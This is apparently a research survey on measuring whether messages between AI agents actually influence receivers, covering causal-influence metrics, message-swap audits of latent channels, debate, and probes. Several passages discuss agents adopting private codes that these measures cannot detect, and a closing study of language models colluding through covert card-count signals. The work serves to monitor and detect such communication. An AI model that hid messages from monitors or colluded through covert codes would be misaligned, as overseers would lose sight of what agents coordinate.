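$$CIC(s)=\sum_m p(m)\sum_a p(a\mid m,s)\log_2\frac{p(a\mid m,s)}{p(a\mid s)},\qquad p(a\mid s)=\sum_m p(m)\,p(a\mid m,s)$$

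Take a worker that follows the word 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other rooms:

| Word the worker hears | Goes north | Goes east | Goes south | Goes west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "north" | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "east" | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| "south" | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| "west" | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

With equal weights on the four words, the worker goes to each room 25% of the time on average, so its choice of room has 2 bits of uncertainty. Once the word is fixed, the uncertainty is $-0.7\log_2 0.7-3\times 0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 1.36$ bits. CIC is the difference, 0.64 bits. It would be 2 bits for a worker that always followed the word. If the worker ignored the word, all four rows would be the same and CIC would be 0.

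This corrects both errors. A worker that follows the sign on the wall goes to the same room whatever the scout says, so its CIC is 0. A worker with randomly wired buttons has a CIC of 2 bits, because the wiring stays fixed while the word changes. But CIC can't detect encoding, because a private code only reorders the rows of the table.

The sign creates a back-door path, a route that links the message to the action through a common cause. Substituting the word closes this path only if the worker's other inputs stay fixed. Lowe and colleagues could easily keep these inputs fixed in their main experiments because each round was independent of the last. This is harder for agents with memory, since an event several steps ago may have shaped both the present message and the present action. Jaques and colleagues therefore hold fixed both what the receiver sees and the internal state of its network.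 For a language-model agent, the equivalent is the entire prompt, including earlier messages, notes and tool outputs. A message can look unimportant when other parts of the prompt repeat it. If the worker's notes already contain "north", for example, changing the latest message to "east" may have little effect.

### The choice of weights

Because of the weights $p(m)$, the measured influence falls as the scout improves, even if the worker doesn't change. The algorithm of Lowe and colleagues sets each weight to the probability that the sender would choose that message given what it saw. When the target is in the north room, a scout that is always right says "north" with certainty, so the other three words get a weight of zero. CIC is then 0 bits, even if the worker follows every word. With a scout that is right 85% of the time, CIC is 0.85 bits.

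Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, illustrate this problem with an example in which one agent almost always says "u" and its partner repeats whatever it hears. If the first agent says "u" 99% of the time, CIC is 0.08 bits, even though the partner copies every message. They fix this by giving every possible message the same weight, which raises the result to 1 bit.

With equal weights, CIC can stay high after suppression even though no content gets through. If the scout says "north" whatever it sees, CIC is still 2 bits, because the worker would follow the other three words if it heard them. For the four rooms, it is better to weight each word by how often the scout uses it across all the rooms, since the worker can't tell in advance which room the scout has seen. This is close to the formula of Jaques and colleagues, which conditions the weights on the receiver's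 view. The table compares the three choices for a worker that always follows the word.

| Scout | Weights from the scout's view of this room | Weights from its use of words across all rooms | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Right 85% of the time | 0.85 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Picks words at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Always says "north" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

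None of the columns shows whether the influence helps. A worker that obeys a random scout is fully influenced by it but finds the target only 25% of the time.

### Signals that nobody reads

Lowe and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that signalling can arise without listening. They trained pairs of small neural networks on matrix games. In each round, both players saw each player's payoff table, sent each other one symbol in turn, and then chose their moves simultaneously. The games had 2, 4 or 8 moves per player and 4, 6 or 10 symbols. When the payoffs never changed, the players did not learn to signal. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made each player's move harder to predict.

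With random payoffs, speaker consistency rose to 0.20, 0.51 and 0.54 nats for the three sizes of game, against less than 0.02 for random messages, so the players seemed to have learned to announce their moves. Speaker consistency was about the same when the researchers repeated the training and replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery. The reward was also about the same. In the smallest game, players earned 1.43 on average with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

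| Training condition | 2 moves | 4 moves | 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for moves and messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Messages were linked to moves because each player used the same hidden layers to choose both. To choose moves well, the last hidden layer must sort situations by the move they call for. The message output takes its input from that layer, so its symbols tend to follow the same sorting even if its own weights are random. When players used separate networks for moves and messages, the link almost disappeared. The researchers found the same pattern in repeated games where players remembered the previous five rounds.

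Measured by CIC, the messages had almost no effect on the other player. The published values average 1.408 for the smallest games, 1.797 for the middle size and 2.303 for the largest. The 1.408 can't be mutual information alone, because the mutual information between a message and a choice of two moves cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The values have a floor of $\ln M$ for $M$ symbols, which is 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 in the three games. Lowe and colleagues report this floor as the value when changing the message has no effect. Subtracting it leaves 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 nats. The value was within 2% of the floor in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

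The players ignored the messages, even though these contained accurate information about each other's moves. The researchers tested the value of this information with probes, small classifiers that tried to predict the opponent's move. Removing the message hardly lowered a probe's accuracy, because the payoffs already revealed the move. The weights on the networks' message inputs were still about as large as those on the payoffs. Large weights therefore don't prove that a network uses the messages, although weights of zero would rule it out.

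These networks had 100 hidden units or fewer, and this report covers no equivalent experiment with language models. But a language-model agent also uses one network to write its messages and choose its actions. Lowe and colleagues suspect that spurious signalling can occur wherever messages and actions share layers. If so, the measured bits per message could stay steady through a long run even though receivers have stopped acting on the messages.

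### Deleting, scrambling and retraining

A more direct test is to cut the channel and see whether the team does worse. Take the earlier team whose scout always says "north" while the worker relies on a shared file. If a researcher deletes the message, the worker gets an input it never saw in training and might wait for a report that doesn't come. The team would then succeed less often even though the message carried no information. The test can also miss a message that the worker uses. If a truthful message and the file both give the location, deleting the message may change nothing, even if the worker normally relies on it.

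Lowe and colleagues warn against setting messages to zero at test time because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Yet their formal definition of positive listening compares the receiver's response to a message with its response to a vector of zeros. A receiver would therefore meet the definition even if its response changed only because the zeros were unfamiliar.

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues analyse the same problem for teams of language models. Removing a message can shift the distribution of prompts that later agents see, and that shift can bias the reward. They treat the size of the shift and the size of the bias separately. If a later prompt includes the message word for word and the sender never sends an empty one, every prompt with the message removed is new to the receiver, so the shift is as large as it can be. The bias may still be small if the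 receiver handles the missing message well. If no later agent reads the message, both are zero.

Better substitutes keep more of the original message's form. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) compares four substitutes for latent messages between models that write by refining a passage as a whole: zeros, random numbers with the same mean and spread as the message, the message from another example, and a message the receiver generated itself. If zeros lower performance and random numbers don't, the receiver needs an input of the usual size but not the message's content. If a message from another example lowers performance, the content specific to this task matters. The self-generated message tests whether the benefit comes from the partner, since the extra input might help regardless of who wrote it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) also swaps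 messages between examples to measure CIC on language models.

Retraining without the channel avoids the unfamiliar input because the agents learn to do without messages. Bouchacourt and Baroni did this with a game in which one agent sees a fruit, the other sees two tools, and they exchange single symbols until one of them picks a tool. Agents with memory chose the better tool 97.4% of the time with messages and 88.5% without. Random choice would give about 50%, but some tools suit most fruits, so agents could do well without knowing the fruit. High success is therefore weak evidence of communication. The share of games in which each agent influenced the other at least once differed much more, at 78% with messages and 4% without.

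The comparison requires training a second team without a channel. It shows what a channel adds to learning, but a monitor needs to know what the messages do at a particular checkpoint. Equal rewards don't rule out communication, because the team without a channel may have learned a fixed convention that works just as well.

| Intervention | What a drop in performance may mean |
|---|---|
| Delete the message or set it to zero | The content mattered, or the receiver met an unfamiliar input |
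| Replace it with random numbers of similar size | The content mattered, or the receiver needed a realistic message |
| Replace it with a message from another task | Content specific to this task mattered, or the new message misled the receiver |
| Scramble messages throughout training | The team needed real messages to learn its strategy |
| Retrain without the channel | The team needed a channel to learn its strategy |

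Performance is also a coarse outcome, since a receiver can change its behaviour without changing its score. If the receiver's action probabilities are unavailable, researchers can estimate the change in behaviour by sampling replies to both versions of the message, but the samples can differ by chance even when the message has no effect. For example, if a receiver chooses between two rooms by a coin toss and researchers collect two replies to each version, the share of replies choosing a given room will differ between versions by 37.5 percentage points on average.

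*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) subtracts a noise floor from the measured effect of changing a message. The noise floor is the difference between two sets of replies to the unchanged message. The paper measures these differences with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite whenever an action appeared under one version of the message and never under the other, which happens often in small samples. To test whether an agent listens at all, the paper compares its response to the actual message with its average response to other messages the sender could have sent in the same state.

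### Influence that arrives later

The one-step version of CIC measures only the effect on the receiver's next action, so it misses cases where a worker passes the scout's report to a third agent, or remembers it and uses it ten steps later. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of listening, in which a message changes the receiver's action, its own next message or its private state. Bouchacourt and Baroni include the first two by measuring a message's effect on the partner's choice and reply together.

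To cover several steps, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much all the earlier messages together affect one action. Let $x_t$ be the receiver's full history up to step $t$, and let $x'_t$ be the same history without the messages. Then

$$CIC=H(a_t\mid x'_t)-H(a_t\mid x_t)$$

The second term comes directly from the receiver's action probabilities. The first comes from a version of the receiver's network that gets zeros in place of the messages and is trained to predict the real receiver's actions. The zeros are harmless here because this version learns to work with them. In the four-room task, it would learn to give each room a probability of 25%, while a worker that receives "north" and follows it gives north 100%, a gap of 2 bits.

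This measure can miss influence that has already taken effect, because the history without messages still includes the receiver's own past actions. If the worker hears "north" and starts walking north, its earlier steps predict its later ones, so the message adds little to the prediction even though it started the walk. Measuring the full effect requires changing the message at the start and rerunning the whole rollout.

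Reruns take a lot of compute, and the amount grows with the number of substitute messages, receivers and steps. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the sender's own distribution and following only nearby agents for a limited time. Some such sampling is unavoidable when messages are paragraphs of text, but it can miss rare messages, which may be the important ones. If the scout reports a fire in 1% of rollouts, a sample of 50 messages will contain no report of fire about 60% of the time, and the estimate will then leave out how the worker responds to one.

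### Influence as a reward

Jaques and colleagues used causal influence to train agents as well as to study them. Five agents played two games about shared resources. In Cleanup, they had to clean a river before apples would grow, and in Harvest, apples grew back more slowly if the agents picked too many. An agent earned extra reward when its message made the others' likely actions differ from their average over the messages it might have sent. In expectation, this reward equals the mutual information between the message and the other agents' actions, given the situation.

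Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples than agents whose messages were trained only on the task reward. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone. The receivers' actions were still trained only on the task reward, so they had no incentive to respond to useless messages. Across 100 training settings, agents that were influenced more tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

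Influence was also concentrated in time, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Instantaneous coordination was high in those steps but not over whole games. A plot of the average alone could therefore hide the loss of a few important exchanges.

Eccles and colleagues instead reward the receiver for acting differently when messages differ, because agents often get stuck without communicating. If the scout speaks at random, the worker does best to ignore it, and then the scout has no incentive to send informative messages. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) reported that removing an influence objective slowed learning and lowered final performance in some environments.

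Rewarding influence could help prevent suppression but not encoding. It also makes CIC less useful as an independent check, because agents trained to score well on it might do so without communicating anything useful, particularly if the receiver earns the reward too.

### Coordination without an intervention

Someone with only the records of a run can't substitute messages but can still test whether the agents behave as a group. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for synergy, which is information about the future that several agents provide together and none provides alone. For example, if two lamps are each red or green at random and a door opens only when their colours match, neither lamp alone helps predict whether the door will open, but the two together determine it, so they carry 1 bit of synergy.

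Riedl's main score compares the whole group with its members:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is a measure of the whole group at time $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is the state of agent $k$. If $V$ records whether the two lamps match, and this doesn't change between steps, the score is $1-0-0=1$ bit. If both lamps always show the same colour, and $V$ is that colour, the score is $1-1-1=-1$ bit, even though the lamps are perfectly coordinated. Two further tests cover pairs and triples of agents.

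In the experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the total had to match a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't see each other's guesses or send messages. If they all adjusted the same way, the total tended to swing back and forth past the target, so they needed to play different roles. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts and compared the scores with those from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys stable roles. The other shifted guesses in time, which disrupts coordination.

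After correction for sampling bias, the typical score was above zero under all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, no more than chance would produce without any synergy. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so this score is poorly suited to monitoring a single training run. In the test on triples, agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error only when the prompt told them to consider what the others might do. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

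These agents exchanged no messages, so their coordination must have come from elsewhere, such as the feedback they all received. A positive score is therefore not evidence of communication, and Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order of events. The score doesn't show which agent influenced which, or through what channel. Successful communication can even lower the score, because once the scout has told the worker where the target is, both agents have that fact and the formula subtracts it twice.

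Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that overlap between agents can make the score negative even when synergy exists. Separating the overlap from the synergy requires a definition of shared information, and the competing definitions rest on requirements that can't all be met at once. A full separation is also intractable for six or more variables, and tests on pairs miss any synergy that needs three or more agents. If a team's official messages have almost no causal influence but its actions remain closely coordinated, it would be worth searching for another channel, though common feedback could produce the same pattern.

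## How is the listener test run on language-model agents?

Computing CIC requires knowing the receiver's response to every possible message. If there are only four possible one-word messages, that takes four runs. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $100{,}000^{20}=10^{100}$ different messages of 20 tokens, and the numbers in a latent message can vary almost continuously. Researchers can test only a few alternative messages, so the result depends on which ones they choose.

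### Borrowing a message from another task

Nearly all possible messages are gibberish and would be as unfamiliar to the receiver as a missing one. A message swap avoids this by using a message that the same sender wrote for a different task instance, which has the sender's usual style but content for the wrong task. Researchers can shuffle the messages within a batch of tasks so that no task keeps its own. As Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) point out in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, any change in average performance must then come from the pairing of messages with tasks, because the receiver gets exactly the same set of messages as before.

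If a worker always follows the scout's message and the scout is right 85% of the time, swapping in a message from a randomly chosen other rollout lowers the worker's success from 85% to 25%. If the scout always says "north", the swap changes nothing, which is the correct result after complete suppression. Like CIC, a swap can't detect encoding.

The choice of replacement message also affects the result. If the researcher borrows messages only from rollouts with a different target, the worker succeeds 5% of the time, when the scout in the borrowed rollout mistakenly named the room that is right for this one. The drop is then 80 points instead of 60, and the extra 20 points come from misleading the worker.

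*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* shows how large this effect can be. On 1,000 science questions, with the two supporting facts split between two agents, the receiver scored 80.8% with the correct message, 72.6% with no message and 46.8% with a message swapped in from another example, which had a different answer where possible. Swapping therefore lowered the score by 34.0 points, of which 8.2 came from losing the correct message and 25.8 from the harm done by the wrong one.

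Changing a single fact gives a sharper test, because the experimenter can predict how the receiver's answer should change. In another task from the same paper, one agent knew which of ten slots to look up and the other held the table of codes. When the researchers changed the relevant code in the table, the first agent answered with the new code every time. The researchers had trained the message channel for each task with direct supervision, so the result shows what such a channel can carry but not whether agents would develop one from a task reward.

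### Four settings and five measures

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu ran the most detailed swap test so far, an audit of LatentMAS. Zou, Qiu and colleagues introduced this system in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). A language model normally turns its last internal state into a token, then takes that token as its next input. A LatentMAS agent instead applies a linear correction to the state and uses the result as its next input. After a set number of steps, it passes its key-value cache to the next agent, which puts it in front of its own. The cache holds the numbers that each layer has stored about everything the model has processed so far. Only the last agent writes text.

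Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than their baselines. They also prove that the transfer is lossless, so the receiver produces the same output as it would if given the sender's output directly. The proof shows that the content arrives intact, but the receiver can still ignore it.

The audit runs the receiver in four settings, with the same prompt, weights and decoding procedure each time:

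- **No message:** The receiver works alone.
- **Current-example message:** The sender's real message for this problem.
- **Other-example message:** A message of similar length that the sender produced for another problem in the same test set. Zhang and Emu average over four of these.
- **Self-generated message:** A message the receiver produces for itself, through the same interface and with the same amount of computation.

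Let $U$ be the receiver's accuracy in each setting and $D$ the average distance between its predictions in two settings. The five measures are:

| Measure | Definition | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | $I(M;X)$ | Whether the message reveals a fact $X$ about the sender, mainly whether its own answer is correct |
| Positive listening | $D_{\text{current, none}}$ | Whether having a message changes the receiver's predictions |
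| CIC | $D_{\text{current, other}}$ | Whether it matters which example the message came from |
| Content-attributable gain | $U_{\text{current}}-U_{\text{other}}$ | Whether this example's content improves accuracy |
| Self-substitution gap | $U_{\text{current}}-U_{\text{self}}$ | Whether the sender adds anything the receiver couldn't produce itself |

The first measure is a lower bound on mutual information, with the sampling limits that such bounds have. The distance $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ is

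$$D(P,Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12 H(P)-\tfrac12 H(Q)$$

This measure is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap. It equals the original CIC formula applied to only two messages, each weighted one half. For the worker that follows the word 70% of the time, comparing "north" with "east" gives $1.72-1.36\approx 0.37$ bits, against 0.64 bits for all four words.

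### A small total can hide two large effects

The total effect of adding a message splits exactly into two parts:

$$U_{\text{current}}-U_{\text{none}}=(U_{\text{other}}-U_{\text{none}})+(U_{\text{current}}-U_{\text{other}})$$

The first part is the effect of a message about the wrong problem, and the second is the content-attributable gain. Zhang and Emu ran two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The effects below are in percentage points.

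| Benchmark and model | Problems | Runs per problem | Total effect | Other-example message | This example's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

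For the 4B model on GSM8K, a message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and replacing it with the message about the right problem raised accuracy by 5.17 points. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. Because the two effects nearly cancelled, removing the message changed accuracy by only one point, so a test that only removed it could wrongly suggest that the channel did almost nothing. The drop may differ for other kinds of irrelevant message, because a LatentMAS cache also contains the sender's input. A swapped cache therefore includes another problem's question, which could be especially distracting. With the 8B model, the estimates for both effects had the opposite sign.

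On MATH-500, messages helped the 4B model solve nine more of the 60 problems. On average, messages about other problems gave a gain of five, and having the right content added four more. The interval for the content effect barely excludes zero, running from 0.42 to 12.50 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show why a message about the wrong problem helps. It may give the model a useful example of how to work through a problem, or just more computation before it answers.

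The test also compares the sender's message with one the receiver generates for itself. On GSM8K with the 4B model, the receiver scored 5.17 points higher with the sender's message than with a swapped one, but 2.00 points lower than with its own, although the interval for the second difference includes zero. On MATH-500 with the 8B model, it scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. Zhang and Emu take this as evidence that a separate agent can add value. But the receiver kept most of that advantage when the message was about the wrong problem, so the value seems to have had little to do with the specific problem.

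### Why a change in prediction may not change the answer

In several runs with the 4B model, changing the message greatly shifted the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These shifts didn't reliably improve accuracy on GSM8K or ARC-Challenge, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose even in runs where the first-token probabilities barely changed. The first token is a small part of a reply that could run to 2,048 tokens. It may determine only whether the model opens with "First" or "Let's", while a small change early in the reasoning can lead to a different answer. Divergence, like the original CIC, also doesn't show whether the message's influence helps.

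Zhang and Emu count an effect as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lies within one point of zero. An interval that merely includes zero may also include large effects. None of the content or self-substitution effects they plot for GSM8K and MATH-500 meets this standard. With 40 problems run once each, one problem changes the score by 2.5 points. Narrowing the 12-point interval for the 4B model on MATH-500 to 2 points would take roughly 36 times as many problems.

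### Checking the test itself

A swap test can give a wrong result because of a software error, so the audit includes three checks with known answers:

1. Prevent the receiver from reading the message. Swapping it should then make no difference beyond numerical noise. A larger difference means that something about the message reaches the receiver by another path.
2. Put the current message through the swapping code in place of the other-example message. CIC and the content-attributable gain should both be zero. Any other value means that the code changes something besides the message's identity.
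3. Start with the other-example message and restore every part of the current one. The receiver should return fully to its original behaviour. If it doesn't, the list of parts is incomplete.

The third check comes from a method for finding which parts of a latent message matter. Researchers restore some layers or positions $C$ and calculate

$$\frac{L_{\text{restored}(C)}-L_{\text{other}}}{L_{\text{current}}-L_{\text{other}}}$$

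where $L$ measures how strongly the receiver favours the reference answer. A value near 1 means that the restored parts account for nearly all of the difference, and a value near 0 means that they contribute little.

Zhang and Emu also measure how closely the replacements resemble real messages, and they repeat identical runs to see how much the receiver varies without intervention. They use noise and scrambled messages only as diagnostics.

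Passing these checks shows that the intervention works as intended, but the results come from two small models, at most 100 problems per benchmark and one communication system. The audit did not change either model's weights or compare checkpoints, so it provides no evidence about how training affects messages.

### Does the receiver need the message?

On these benchmarks, the receiver sees the whole question and could often answer it alone. A small content effect could therefore mean that the channel is broken or that the receiver already has what it needs. To distinguish these cases, Cheng and colleagues built a task that the receiver can't solve alone. The sender sees a freshly generated list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up signal word. The receiver sees one of the signal words and has to pick the matching name.

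Given the right cache from LatentMAS, the receiver, Qwen3-8B, answered all 500 problems correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a list that couldn't be used to answer the question, it scored 23–25%, about chance. With a cache from another problem, it scored about 11%, and its answer matched the other problem's in 64–65% of cases, so it was clearly using the cache's contents.

On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, the cache's content had almost no effect on the same system's accuracy. Cheng and colleagues used 500 problems and five runs per condition, enough to establish that swapping caches changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points for the 4B, 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3. They chose this margin because it matched the average gain that Zou and colleagues had reported over text messages. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping in another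 problem's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Anyone who tested only with zeros would have attributed the 14.7-point drop to lost communication, when almost all of it came from lacking a realistic cache.

This is hard to reconcile with the 5.17-point content effect that Zhang and Emu found for the 4B model on GSM8K. The larger study is stronger evidence that the usual effect is small, but it used problems from GSM8K's training set, and other differences in setup may also matter.

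A channel can also fail when the receiver needs the content. Cheng and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two other systems. KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache, transferred part of the content. C2C, which uses a trained network to translate one model's cache for another, showed no detectable transfer.

### Removing and replacing text messages

Researchers can swap a text message in the same way and rerun everything that follows it. As Chen and colleagues explain in *The Trace Is the State*, the rerun is exact only if the log contains everything that later agents depend on, including tool results, memory and decisions about who acts next. Researchers can redraw random components, but this adds noise. If an agent depends on something outside the log, such as a live database that has since changed, restoring the text doesn't restore the original situation.

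This method assigns credit by comparing messages that the sender might have written for the same problem. If a scout always reports the target's room correctly, every alternative message for a target in the north room is "north". No message gets more credit than another, even though the worker depends entirely on what the scout sends. The credit therefore shows whether a message was better than the sender's usual ones, but a message swap is needed to test whether the team needs the content at all.

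Credit also becomes harder to measure in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues sampled four alternatives for the first message and continued each one four times. They split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves gave the same ranking of the alternatives. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. The correlation fell mainly because the alternatives differed less in value in the ten-agent chain. A model trained to predict a message's value avoids the reruns but was much less accurate. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.29 with those from a more thorough set of reruns, compared with 0.69 for rankings from four actual continuations.

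In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) removed single messages from teams in which five agents proposed solutions and a sixth combined them. They tested two models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 1,000 problems each. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most probable token, identical inputs led to different outcomes in 2.1% of comparisons for Gemma and 7.3% for gpt-oss. A single changed answer after removing a message is therefore weak evidence that the message mattered.

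Researchers also replaced messages with neutral text of the same word count. For one selected group of helpful messages, success was 25.5 points higher with the message than without it, and 20.0 points higher than with neutral text. The remaining 5.5 points came from having some text in that position.

All the messages in this group proposed a wrong answer. In one problem, a message gave a formula that leads to the correct 7.00 mm but concluded that the answer was 1.73 mm. The combining agent was right in 13 of 40 attempts with this message and in none of 20 without it. In new runs, 34 of 73 selected wrong-answer messages passed a test for being helpful, whereas Yang and colleagues would expect at most 11 to 21 to pass by chance. The result depended partly on one benchmark, and the evidence for gpt-oss was much weaker. Even so, it suggests that a sender's correctness is a poor measure of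 how useful its message is, although the audit of latent channels uses correctness as its main test of signalling.

Zhang and Emu describe work by Shen and colleagues (2025), who changed an agent's text and measured how errors and insights spread through teams whose agents were connected in different ways.

### Does debate do better than voting?

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. Holding the vote before the agents read each other's answers gives a baseline without messages. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 76.9% for an immediate vote, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single agent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the respective figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%.

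The researchers explain this with a model in which each agent keeps a tally of support for each answer and adds its peers' answers to it. If every agent has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, then on average 60% of the answers it reads are right, and adding them to the tally leaves its expected belief in the right answer at 60%. Debate can move individual agents towards or away from the truth, but it doesn't improve them on average unless something favours correct answers. When the researchers stopped agents from abandoning a correct answer, average accuracy with Qwen rose to 82% or more, but doing this requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

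The agents were certainly reading the messages, but strong influence can make a team worse. On arithmetic problems with Qwen, the immediate vote was right 99% of the time, but the vote after three rounds of debate among all five agents was right only 67%. The agents probably began to share each other's mistakes, which removed the advantage of combining independent answers.

Debate beat voting in some cases, including medical questions where the agents had different professional roles (84.2% against 82.4%). The models were small by current standards. Every agent also saw the same question, so the results provide little evidence about teams where each agent has information the others need.

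Some debate systems also give agents a summary of the messages. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes a system that adds the previous round's majority answer to every prompt. A swap test that replaces a message in such a system also has to recalculate the majority answer. Otherwise, the original message still affects the receiver through that answer.

### Repeating the test at every checkpoint

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, tracked a version of the swap test through a training run. In their Interlat system, the sender passes on the internal states it would have used to write out a plan. The training objective rewards the receiver for making different predictions when it gets the right message than when it gets one from another task. The plotted measure stayed near 0.69, the value for no difference, for about 2,200 steps and then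 dropped sharply. Until then, the receiver was apparently ignoring the task-specific content of the messages.

Swapping messages also changed performance after training. On familiar household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 70.48% of the time with the right message, 61.43% with another task's message and 62.14% with none. Another task's message thus lowered success by 0.71 points compared with no message, and replacing it with the right one raised success by 9.05 points, for a total gain of 8.34.

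The receiver had been trained to react to swaps, so its sensitivity to them was no longer an independent check. Du and colleagues noticed that a model could score well by favouring odd tokens that increased the difference without helping the task. They added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those it would make if given the plan in words.

For a team trained only on a task reward, the full audit at each checkpoint would produce a curve for each of the four settings. The tasks and the pairings should stay the same throughout, but the replacement messages have to come from the current sender, because old messages may become unfamiliar as the agents' language changes. The gap between the curves for real and swapped messages is the content-attributable gain. Several changes could make it fall to zero:

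| What training changed | Success with real messages | Success with swapped messages | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: truthful scout, worker listens | 85% | 25% | 60 points |
| Scout always says "north" | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Worker stops listening and guesses | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Worker learns to read a sign on the wall | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Scout and worker adopt a private code | 85% | 25% | 60 points |

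Researchers can use tasks with freshly generated facts that only the scout can see, so the worker can't get them from another source. If the scout's messages don't help the worker, either the scout has stopped sending useful information or the worker has stopped listening. To tell which, researchers can give the current worker messages saved from an early checkpoint. If these still help, the worker is listening and the scout has changed. If they don't, the worker may have stopped listening or may now expect a different code.

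Some training methods already generate much of the data for a rougher check. Chen and colleagues sample alternative messages to assign credit, then estimate influence from how often each alternative leads to success. If one message always leads to success and another always to failure, the choice between them carries 1 bit about the outcome. With four alternatives and four continuations each, small-sample bias adds roughly 0.14 bits to the estimate. Like CIC, the estimate can also fall as a scout becomes more reliable.

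## What can a probe recover from messages and hidden states?

A message swap shows whether the worker needs what the scout sends, but it gives little evidence of where content gets lost between them. Probes can help locate the loss. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a message or from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer for every token.

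To build a probe for the four-room task, a researcher collects a few thousand of the scout's messages and records the target's true room for each. The researcher then converts long messages to numbers, usually with another language model. The probe trains on most of the message-room pairs and predicts the room for the rest. The held-out messages should come from different tasks, because otherwise the probe might just recognise a task it has seen. Most probes are linear, which means they predict from a weighted sum of their inputs.

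### Three places to look

Researchers can probe for the room in the scout's hidden state before it writes, in the message itself, and in the worker's hidden state after it reads. Comparing the three gives a rough diagnosis:

| Scout's state | Message | Worker's state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Found | The fact got through |
| Found | Not found | Not found | The scout left it out |
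| Found | Not found | Found | The worker decoded something the probe couldn't, or learned the room another way |
| Found | Found | Not found | The worker didn't take it in |
| Not found | Not found | Not found | The scout never registered it |

Encoding should produce the pattern in the third row, but that pattern has two possible explanations. Swapping messages between two tasks can distinguish them. If the probe then recovers the other task's room from the worker's state, the fact came through the message.

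*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) studies pairs of language models that count cards at blackjack and signal the count through innocent-looking remarks, with upbeat ones meaning that the count is favourable. The models had agreed on this code and did not develop it in training. The researchers took the receiver's hidden state at the last token of the sender's message and translated it into related words. These words matched the true range of the count in 41% to 62% of hands, depending on the range, and did so more often than they matched any other range.

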